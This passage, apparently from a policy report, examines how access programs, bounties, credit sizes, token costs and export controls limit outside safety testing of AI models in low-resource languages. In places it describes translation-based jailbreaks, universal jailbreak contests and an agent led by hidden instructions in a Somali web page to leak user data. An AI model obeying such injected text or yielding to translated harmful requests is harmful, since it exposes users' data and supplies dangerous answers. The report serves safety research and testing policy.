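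The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for other US and foreign partners.

The interruption was probably too short to leave many failures undiscovered. It could have disrupted studies in progress, but it would have affected every language equally. The precedent is more worrying, because a company with full identity checks could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, which would mostly affect the people who speak these languages. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic began to introduce identity checks in April and may ask for a government document and a selfie.

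Identity checks may already discourage some people who meet the residence rule. In November, one user with a Chinese passport told EconoTimes they had passed a review but later lost access, while others said they had kept it. These are individual reports, and Anthropic had published no count of checks or closures, so it's unclear how common the problem is. Still, a Uyghur or Tibetan researcher living abroad on a Chinese passport would have reason to doubt that an account would last for a whole project.

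Companies that depend on commercial models have drawn a similar lesson from the shutdown. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the security company Black Duck described security leaders as wary of services that a provider can withdraw from the global market. Language researchers with the same worry might choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. This would make their results more secure but leave the commercial models with less scrutiny.

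### Affiliation and record

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program accepts applications from people who currently belong to a university or another research body, and from nonprofits that do research. OpenAI does not require a doctorate, publications or red-teaming experience. It encourages early-stage researchers to apply and says it is especially interested in people with limited money and institutional support. A doctoral student at a Nigerian university fits that description well.

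The rule prevents people who have local knowledge but no research post from applying alone. A pharmacist in Kano may know which products poison people and what customers call them, but can apply only if a research organisation or nonprofit takes part. The same goes for an independent programmer who builds Hausa software. Both could still contribute by joining a university's project.

Informal research groups are a borderline case. OpenAI checks the legitimacy of applicants and their institutions to prevent fraud, and a new volunteer group may have little paperwork to show. Masakhane received OpenAI credits for the Uhura tests, but OpenAI employees were among the co-authors, so this is weak evidence of how an unknown group would fare. OpenAI does not publish how many applications it rejects or which languages they concerned, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the check discourages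 small organisations.

Credits also stay with the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again. This rule is hardest on people with short contracts, whatever language they study.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a stricter scheme, with applications open from 23 November 2026. The scheme gives successful applicants three paid-level ChatGPT seats for up to 12 months. The lead researcher must be a faculty member or postdoctoral researcher who has published in the past three years in biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics or physics.

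The eligible fields for lead applicants do not include linguistics, medicine, public health or the social sciences, so expertise in Hausa or poisoning does not qualify someone to lead an application. But two of the three seats are for collaborators at academic institutions, and OpenAI does not publish a field requirement for them. A computer scientist could therefore apply and invite a Hausa linguist as a collaborator.

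The omission is weak evidence for the third premise, because OpenAI did not design this scheme for safety testing. The scheme supports scientific work with ChatGPT and does not include API credits, so it would not pay for a comparison of thousands of answers. The safety test it would suit best is a long conversation conducted by a speaker, where knowledge of the language helps most. The omission shows which disciplines OpenAI chose to support in general research, but it doesn't exclude linguists from the main route for safety research.

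Bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they find, require a different kind of record. For a 2025 contest, Anthropic (2025) invited applications from anyone who was "an experienced red teamer" or had shown skill at finding jailbreaks. Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty must give their name, affiliation and relevant experience. These rules don't exclude any language, but they favour people who have already done such work, and most published work of this kind is in English. Singapore's first contest, by contrast, recruited linguists and sociologists.

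### Subject

OpenAI lists seven areas of interest for its credits, and this list affects what researchers do with their access once they qualify. The areas are alignment, fairness and representation, societal impact, interdisciplinary research, interpretability, misuse potential, and robustness. None of the descriptions mentions low-resource languages, translation or any particular language.

At least four of the areas could include studies of safety failures in low-resource languages. A study of translated weapons questions belongs under misuse potential. A study of over-refusal in Yoruba belongs under fairness and representation, which covers how well models serve people in specific settings. Robustness covers how models respond when the same idea is phrased differently, and whether their weak spots reflect their training data. The entry for interdisciplinary research lists sociolinguistics.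 OpenAI also says its questions are examples and welcomes proposals on others.

So the program does not exclude language research, and it steers applicants only mildly toward other subjects. It lists deception and misuse, but applicants who study language have to work out for themselves how their research connects to the program's priorities. OpenAI judges each proposal partly by its fit with those priorities. A line naming under-tested languages would be easy to add and would make clear that such research fits.

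#### Bounties for safety failures

The bounties influence what people study much more, because they pay only for certain findings. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it turned its biology contest into a continuing private program and doubled the top reward (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic held a contest in 2025 after an earlier one in 2024, which it announced in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

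| Scheme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, 2026 | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Not stated in the announcement | Anyone who applies through the public program |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 | Selected applicants who have a ChatGPT account and sign a confidentiality agreement |
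| Anthropic bounty, 2025 | A universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited testers |
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | A new universal jailbreak in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invited testers |

None of the four announcements includes a rule about language, so an entrant may apparently work in Zulu. The biology bounty's account requirement is a minor obstacle, since OpenAI's country list for ChatGPT includes Ethiopia, Eritrea and Afghanistan. But the announcements do not guarantee graders who can read Zulu. The 2024 contest also called for new techniques, and machine translation has been publicly known as an attack since 2023, so an entry that only translated prompts might not have counted.

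The requirement for a universal jailbreak is a bigger obstacle than language. The 2024 announcement defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that gets a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Suppose there are ten questions and translating them into a given language works 53% of the time, the rate for Zulu against GPT-4. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten work on the first attempt is 0.53^10, or about one in 570. Retries would improve those odds, but a technique that works on about half of dangerous requests could still earn nothing, or a smaller award at the company's discretion.

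These contests also concentrate on weapons and hacking, where a focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense because a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous answers is more useful to an attacker than a single leaked answer. The concern is that a tester with a month to spare can try for $50,000 by attacking biology safeguards, but would get no fixed reward for documenting dangerous household advice in Hausa.

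OpenAI's public bounty may not cover that second kind of finding. It excludes jailbreaks, along with answers that break content rules without a demonstrable effect on safety. An innocent question about a household product is not a jailbreak, and OpenAI will consider, case by case, flaws that open "direct paths to user harm" and have specific remedies. A false claim that a poisonous product is safe meets the harm condition. Whether it has a specific remedy is debatable, because OpenAI could correct the answer about one product and leave the same fault in place for every other. A researcher therefore can't know before doing the work whether the finding will qualify.

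The public bounty does cover one kind of language failure, in which an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, for example in Somali, and leaks its user's data. OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least half the time. This threshold filters out flukes, but it could also exclude real faults in low-resource languages, where models answer less consistently.

Anthropic is drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many different offensive tasks it works on, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could learn the technique. Translating a request into Zulu would score high on the last two, since it needs only one free program and is well known in the field. It could also score high on the number of tasks. The Hausa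 product failure would score near zero on all four because it doesn't involve an attack.

The scale, which Anthropic presents as a work in progress, is a reasonable way to decide which cyber jailbreaks to fix first, but it would be a poor way to rank safety failures in general. Companies that used it that way would handle reports about ordinary users in low-resource languages last, even when people's health was at risk.

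One open route has no list of subjects. In its 2024 announcement, Anthropic asked people to email reports of any potential safety problem in its current systems, with enough detail for staff to reproduce it. A pharmacist could do this without an invitation or an affiliation. But the announcement offers no reward for these reports, and the route helps only people who have already found a problem. The bounties therefore support the steering half of the third premise much better than the Researcher Access Program does.

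### Money

Whether $1,000 is enough depends on the number of answers, their length and the language. Companies usually charge more per token for a model's output than for its input.

#### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. A common design starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and joins sequences that often occur together in its training text. Frequent English words become single tokens, while words from a language that was rare in the training text stay split into several tokens. In the worst case, the tokenizer has learned no joins for that language, and every byte is a separate token.

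The number of bytes depends on the script. In the standard encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, while an Ethiopic or Burmese character takes three. Common greetings show how the ceiling differs.

| Language | Greeting | Characters | Bytes, and so the most tokens possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | hello | 5 | 5 |
| Hausa | sannu | 5 | 5 |
| Zulu | sawubona | 8 | 8 |
| Amharic | selam, in Ethiopic script | 3 | 9 |
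| Burmese | mingalaba, in Burmese script | 9 | 27 |

These are upper limits, and real token counts are normally lower. English usually falls far below its limit because a common word like "hello" is likely to be one token. Hausa and Zulu have modest limits because they use the Latin alphabet, but counts for Amharic and Burmese can go much higher if the tokenizer was trained on little text in those languages. Before writing a budget, a researcher can measure the actual ratio by running the same hundred sentences through a model's tokenizer in English and the target language.

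#### What a study costs

In March, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to a software company's blog (Flowith, 2026). OpenAI's credits do not work on Claude, so these prices are only a guide to what a strong commercial model costs.

Suppose a request takes 50 tokens in English and the answer takes 300. The answer costs 50 × $0.000005 + 300 × $0.000025, or $0.00775. A judge model at the same price reads the request, the answer and 250 tokens of English instructions, then writes a 50-token verdict. That adds 600 × $0.000005 + 50 × $0.000025, or $0.00425, so each graded answer costs 1.2 cents in total.

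The next table repeats the calculation for languages in which requests and answers take more tokens. The third column is based on ten answers to each of the 315 MultiJail requests, the design Zhang and colleagues used.

| Tokens compared with English | Cost per graded answer | One model, one language | Graded answers for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $0.012 | $38 | 83,000 |
| Twice as many | $0.0215 | $68 | 47,000 |
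| Five times as many | $0.050 | $158 | 20,000 |

At these prices, $1,000 is enough for a careful study of one model. Testing English and five languages with the highest token count would cost about $825. Collecting only one answer per request would cut that to about $83, but Zhang and colleagues' results show why that is risky in low-resource languages.

Models that reason before they answer cost more, because companies generally charge for the reasoning as part of the model's output. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning in English before each answer, every answer costs another 2.5 cents. The same $825 then pays for English and three of the expensive languages instead of five, which is still enough for a useful study.

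The $1,000 credit is far too small for a study like Zhang and colleagues', with its 1.9 million answers. It allows about $0.0005 for each answer and its grading, which would buy 20 output tokens from Opus 4.6 with nothing left over. At 1.2 cents each, the total would be $22,800, not counting any extra tokens for Swahili, Bengali or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues mostly used cheaper models, so they probably paid much less, but a researcher with only program credits could not have repeated their study.

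That study was valuable partly because it compared five companies, and OpenAI's credits can't pay for Claude or Gemini. A researcher who relies on the credits can find out that an OpenAI model is less safe in Igbo, but not whether competitors' models are any safer. OpenAI lets researchers apply again for more credits and describe their progress.

Long conversations cost more per attempt because a model normally processes the whole conversation again with each new user message. With the same message lengths, an English conversation of ten messages and ten answers uses 16,250 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, and costs about 16 cents. In a language that needs five times the tokens, it costs 78 cents. At that price, three speakers who each tried 55 conversations would spend about $129. The credit therefore easily covers the tests for which speakers are most useful.

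#### Costs that credits do not cover

The card requirement can be an obstacle even for a researcher with free credits. OpenAI tightly limits how many requests a new account may send, and raises the limits only after the user registers a valid payment method. It charges the work to the credits and places a temporary $5 hold on the card. A researcher without a card that OpenAI accepts must work within the lower limits, so a test with thousands of requests may take far longer.

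Applicants may also wait months for credits. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year, and successful applicants usually receive their credits four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who applies just after the March review waits until June and may not start until late July or August. By then the company may have released a newer model, which a team with its own budget could have started testing on release day. The credits work on any public model, so the researcher can switch, but pilot results from the old one may no longer hold.

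Wages are likely to be the largest expense. At one answer a minute, a native speaker would need more than 52 hours to grade the 3,150 answers in a single language. Grading a one-in-ten sample would take just over five hours, and adding a second grader would double either figure. Writing requests about local dangers takes longer still. OpenAI's credits cover only API use, so a university must pay for this work from other funds. Researchers with little institutional money, whom the program is most intended to help, are the least able to pay graders.

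## Would wider eligibility find more failures?

Under the fourth premise, outsiders would find more safety failures in low-resource languages if companies changed their eligibility criteria. No company is known to have tried this and counted the results, so the evidence is indirect. An eligibility rule may exclude a Hausa speaker who would have found nothing new, or who could run the same test without joining a program. Researchers who qualify may still lack the money or colleagues they need.

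### Testing without joining a program

Researchers in the countries where most Zulu, Hausa and Javanese speakers live can test public models as ordinary customers, as the South African team that studied long conversations did. A careful test of one model in six languages costs about $825, which many funded university teams could pay from their own budgets.

However, *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that users of some non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange. Customers also risk suspension, and Longpre and colleagues report from informal discussions among researchers that fear of this can delay safety work or push it towards milder subjects. These obstacles slow and narrow tests of public models but rarely prevent them.

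Researchers can use open-weight models without approval, and many of the results on low-resource languages come from these models. But running a large one requires a graphics processor (GPU). An essay published by Brookings cites a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African data science platform. Only 1% had a GPU on their premises and 4% paid for one in the cloud, while the other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Small models need less hardware, but their failures are poor evidence about frontier models, which often behave differently in the same language.

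A more serious objection to the premise is that machine translation lets one author cover dozens of languages. Migone tested 78, and Lucas and colleagues point out that translating a harmful request takes no special expertise. If a company admitted 78 new testers who all sent translations of the same list of English requests, they would mostly repeat work that software can do.

Speakers of low-resource languages can contribute questions that nobody would write in English. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency. A tester who translates a list of English questions is unlikely to include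 the phrase, because translation software may produce a different one.

### Shortages of money and people

API credits don't pay for graders or experts, so a shortage of either could limit discovery under any eligibility criteria. Few researchers work on the subject. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 safety studies and found that only 18 meaningfully tested low-resource languages. The teams behind the other 189 presumably had access to the models they studied, so lack of access does not explain why they concentrated on English. The review covers only publications in English, so it may omit some local research.

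For some languages, many graders are available if someone pays them. Microsoft and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language work, collected 90,000 human judgments of AI answers in 10 Indian languages. A follow-up project, Samiksha, collected 100,000 in 11 languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that community health workers helped design Samiksha because they know how people ask about illness and what stops them from getting answers. These workers have the kind of local knowledge a pharmacist in Kano has, and they contributed it without having to qualify for a researcher access program.

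The languages in those projects have many speakers in a country with a large technology industry. Other languages have less stable support. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how 35 volunteers began collecting Burmese data for Cohere's Aya project, then withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. Wider eligibility criteria would not have kept them working.

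Paying graders is a more ordinary obstacle. If two speakers of a language each graded 3,150 answers at one a minute for $15 an hour, their wages would come to $1,575, more than OpenAI's whole credit award. Microsoft has begun to give some laboratories unrestricted money, and NYU (2026) reports that one of its research groups received $25,000. A gift of that size would pay for the same grading in about 15 languages.

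Far larger sums exist outside AI safety. If even 1% of the commitment reported in Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI* (2026) went to safety, that $10 million would transform language testing. The Brookings essay finds that African AI funding goes mainly to health, farming and education. It advises safety researchers to apply for that money by showing how safety failures could damage those projects. For researchers who already qualify for credits, finding money for wages is probably harder than getting access.

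### Whether companies repair what testers find

Even if wider eligibility led to more discoveries, users would benefit little unless companies fixed the failures. At the event that Digital Watch covered, Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, argued that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If he is right, companies have little reason to act on a report of a failure in Igala, whose speakers are a small market.

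Models' safety record in low-resource languages has been mixed since 2023. Single translated requests mostly failed against the commercial models in the South African study, and GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as safe in ten African languages as in English. Publicity about the Zulu failures may have prompted some of that improvement, but better general training could have had the same effect. Several newer open-weight models still have large safety gaps between languages.

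Fixing a failure also depends on finding it, because developers need examples to train on. Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safeguard classifiers on 50 dialects of English. Without extra training, the classifiers were right 82.8% of the time in standard American English and 67.1% on average in the dialects. Training on dialect examples almost closed the gap in accuracy, but the classifiers still missed 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more of the harmful content in six of the dialect communities. Failures are probably harder to fix in Hausa or Khmer, which share far less with English, but companies would still need speakers to supply examples.

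### Records that could settle the question

On this evidence, wider eligibility would probably reveal more local dangers, more failures in long conversations and more failures before models are released. It would add few new findings from direct, translated requests to public models. Developers could test this judgment with records they already hold. The table lists what each explanation predicts.

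| Explanation for undiscovered failures | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Criteria exclude or discourage speakers | Strong language proposals fail on country, affiliation or subject, or never arrive |
| Public access is enough | Rejected applicants run the same tests anyway |
| Money and graders are scarce | Award holders leave credits unspent or drop languages because they cannot pay graders |
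| Translation finds most failures | Speakers find little that translated tests missed |
| Companies do not repair failures | Reported failures still occur several model versions later |

Answering this question would require at least counts of applications and awards by country, language studied and subject, with the reasons for rejection. No developer is known to publish all of this. Microsoft comes closest. It publishes a list of awards from a research program, naming each university and lead researcher and describing the project. One award went to Monash University Malaysia for work on auditing language models. Readers can work out the country and often the subject of an award from the list, but not how many applicants Microsoft rejected.

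Data on rejections matters because the written criteria may not decide who is accepted. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get into its programs. Applicants without connections may get no reply, partly because companies assign few staff to a backlog of applications. If connections still help, adding "low-resource languages" to the list of eligible subjects would help a well-connected American laboratory more than an unknown group in Bamako.

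A company could also test whether wider eligibility finds more failures by giving 20 awards to researchers who meet its current criteria and 20 to fluent speakers who do not. It would pay for grading in both groups and count the confirmed failures it did not already know about. At $1,000 of credits each, the 40 awards would cost $40,000 plus wages.

### Language coverage in tests for weapons and hacking

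Testers need subject expertise as well as the language to check for the dangers that companies test most heavily. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual tests covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Someone testing nerve-agent questions in Hausa must understand both chemistry and Hausa, and few people have such a combination of skills. The brief therefore recommends investing in training more people who do.

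Since nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage.

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | High-priority languages | Full |
| Middle | Additional languages | Basic |
| Lowest | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted research funding |

Companies would choose the high-priority languages by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, available resources, and variety of language families and scripts. Counting available resources favours languages that already have plenty of text. Zulu could easily end up in the lowest tier, although GPT-4 failed more often in Zulu than in any other language the Brown University team tried. The brief partly allows for this by recommending that jailbreak tests cover more languages than other tests, because an attacker can use a language that few ordinary customers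 write in.

The Forum wants native speakers to carry out the attacks themselves. It says testers should vary the language, the cultural setting and the attacker's fluency or technical knowledge, and try requests that mix languages or scripts. It also wants companies to check judge models separately in each language before relying on them, and to report results by language, type of harm and method, along with how often human graders disagreed. Anthropic's safety score pools seven languages, so it falls short of that standard.

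These tests are meant to measure uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. That requires a baseline for each language, such as what a web search in Hausa already reveals. Uplift also depends on local conditions, since an answer that seems harmless elsewhere could give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on biological materials.

Export law limits who can do this work. Test questions and the technical material behind them may fall under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the Export Administration Regulations or similar rules in other countries. A Nigerian chemist with perfect Hausa might therefore be legally barred from reading an American company's test questions, even if every access program accepted her. The questions can also leak through unvetted translators, translation services and grading platforms, and each new language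 adds more of these.

### Reasons for strict criteria

Leaks and export law are two of several good reasons to limit who tests a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes others. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can inspect a safeguard classifier learns what gets past it, and attackers would value that knowledge. Detailed outputs, such as the probabilities a model assigns to words, can reveal trade secrets about its design.

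Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risks with methods from other industries. These include accounts that expire automatically, logs of what each evaluator did, and access limited to the information each task requires. In *Voice and Access in AI*, Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend safety assurance as a way to widen participation without ignoring security concerns. But these measures take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that companies may lack people with the right experience.

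Vetting applicants is also expensive. If a program receives 1,000 applications a year and staff spend two hours on each at $100 an hour, vetting costs $200,000, as much as 200 awards of $1,000. If wider criteria tripled the number of applications, the cost would rise to $600,000. Requiring a university affiliation is a crude but cheap way to avoid much of that work, because the university has already checked who the applicant is.

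Companies have even less choice about legal duties. They cannot exempt an applicant from sanctions or an order like the US directive of June 2026 just because the applicant speaks a useful language.

The strength of these reasons depends on the kind of access. They strongly support strict rules for models with reduced safeguards, unreleased models and weapons test items. They are much weaker for credits on public models, because an ordinary customer can buy the same access. A list of innocent questions in Hausa about household products also contains no secrets that would help an attacker. A company could therefore relax its criteria for credits and keep them strict for everything else.

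### The New Delhi pledge

Companies have promised to do more multilingual testing, but not to change who gets access. On 19 February 2026, at a global AI summit in New Delhi, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere joined several Indian developers in announcing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to The Asia Group. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two voluntary commitments: to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures.

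According to the wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for these languages, with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. The stated aim is for AI to work well across languages. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise by measuring how well a model answers farming questions in Hindi, without testing whether it gives dangerous answers.

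Work of that kind was already under way. Three days before the pledge, Anthropic announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to test its models on farming, law and other local tasks in India. It had also collected better training data in ten languages widely spoken there. This could improve safety indirectly, because a model that understands Tamil better may recognise more harmful requests in it. But it could also make harmful answers more useful, as happened with larger models in Igbo and Swahili.

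Microsoft has published the fullest account of work since the pledge. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists research on evaluation methods with six language regions represented, data projects for European and African languages, and a speech-recognition ranking that covers 39 African languages, though most of this work concerns ability.

Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, launched in July, is more relevant to safety. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a separate network of specialists who will help test AI systems. Microsoft wants the network to include people who know particular languages and cultures. It has not linked the alliance to the pledge, but the alliance is the clearest example of a company seeking testers for their language knowledge.

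The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a civil society group whose launch Digital Watch covered, plans multilingual benchmarks and tests of health information systems. The nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track whether companies keep their summit commitments before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Until it publishes results, outsiders must rely mainly on each company's own account. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed test results regularly so that the pledge does not become a box-ticking exercise.

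### Proposals for wider access

Five changes could bring in more people who know low-resource languages. Published work supports some of them, while the others are inferences from the evidence on costs and access.

| Proposal | Who proposes it | Main cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select testers for language skill | Microsoft does this for its tester network. Extending it to access programs is an inference | Checking fluency and findings | Affiliation and record |
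| Scale credits to token cost | An inference from the cost figures of Lucas and colleagues | Up to 5.6 times the credits per award | Size of the award |
| Let an independent body choose researchers | Longpre and colleagues | Staff to review applications | Affiliation checks and the company's choice of subjects |
| Use national AI safety institutes as hosts | Frontier Model Forum | Public money for staff and secure facilities | Affiliation |
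| Give regional groups computing power | Brookings, Peppin and colleagues | Hardware or cloud time | No criterion |

Selecting for language skill would help people like the pharmacist in Kano, who has no research post. A company could ask another Hausa speaker to interview her for an hour, then pair her with an experienced tester. It would also need people to check her findings, since annotators in Singapore's first contest rejected about 40% of what testers flagged. The Brookings essay advises African teams to specialise in testing their own languages, so that companies have a reason to offer them access. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, told the essay's author that requests for access can meet with scepticism.

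Scaling credits would give researchers the same number of answers whatever language they study:

credit = $1,000 × (tokens in the tested language ÷ tokens in English for the same text)

At the highest ratio that Lucas and colleagues cite, an award would be worth $5,600. If a company made 100 awards with an average ratio of 3, it would give away $300,000 of credits instead of $100,000, though the credits would cost the company less than their list price. The change would be fair, but it might not reveal many more failures while wages remain unpaid.

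An independent body would address favouritism more directly. Under the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, trusted universities or nonprofits could decide which researchers' accounts to protect. This would also answer Bhatia and colleagues' objection that access programs let companies choose their own evaluators. But an independent body can have favourites too. If the trusted universities were all in the United States and Britain, a Malian linguist might be no better off, so the body would need reviewers who know the relevant languages and regions. It also could not override export law.

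National institutes are better placed to handle dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum argues that they can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities for weapons and cyber tests. However, many countries have no such institute, and Urvashi Aneja, the organiser of the Global South network, said at its launch that many countries are unlikely to get one soon. In October, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (Hindustan Times, 2026) was still making the case for one. Languages also cross borders, and an institute in Nigeria could host Hausa speakers from Niger only if its rules allowed foreigners. And a government body may avoid questions that embarrass its own government, such as how a model discusses separatism.

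More computing power would let regional groups study open-weight models without needing a company's permission. Peppin and colleagues recommend it especially for regions where computing is hardest to get. The Brookings essay suggests that African researchers pool their resources, and it cites proposals for the African Union and its members to provide open access to computing. Buying GPUs would not be enough where electricity is unreliable. The essay reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with one in North America. Cloud computing would avoid damage to local hardware and let long tests continue through a power cut, but the groups would again depend on an outside company for access.
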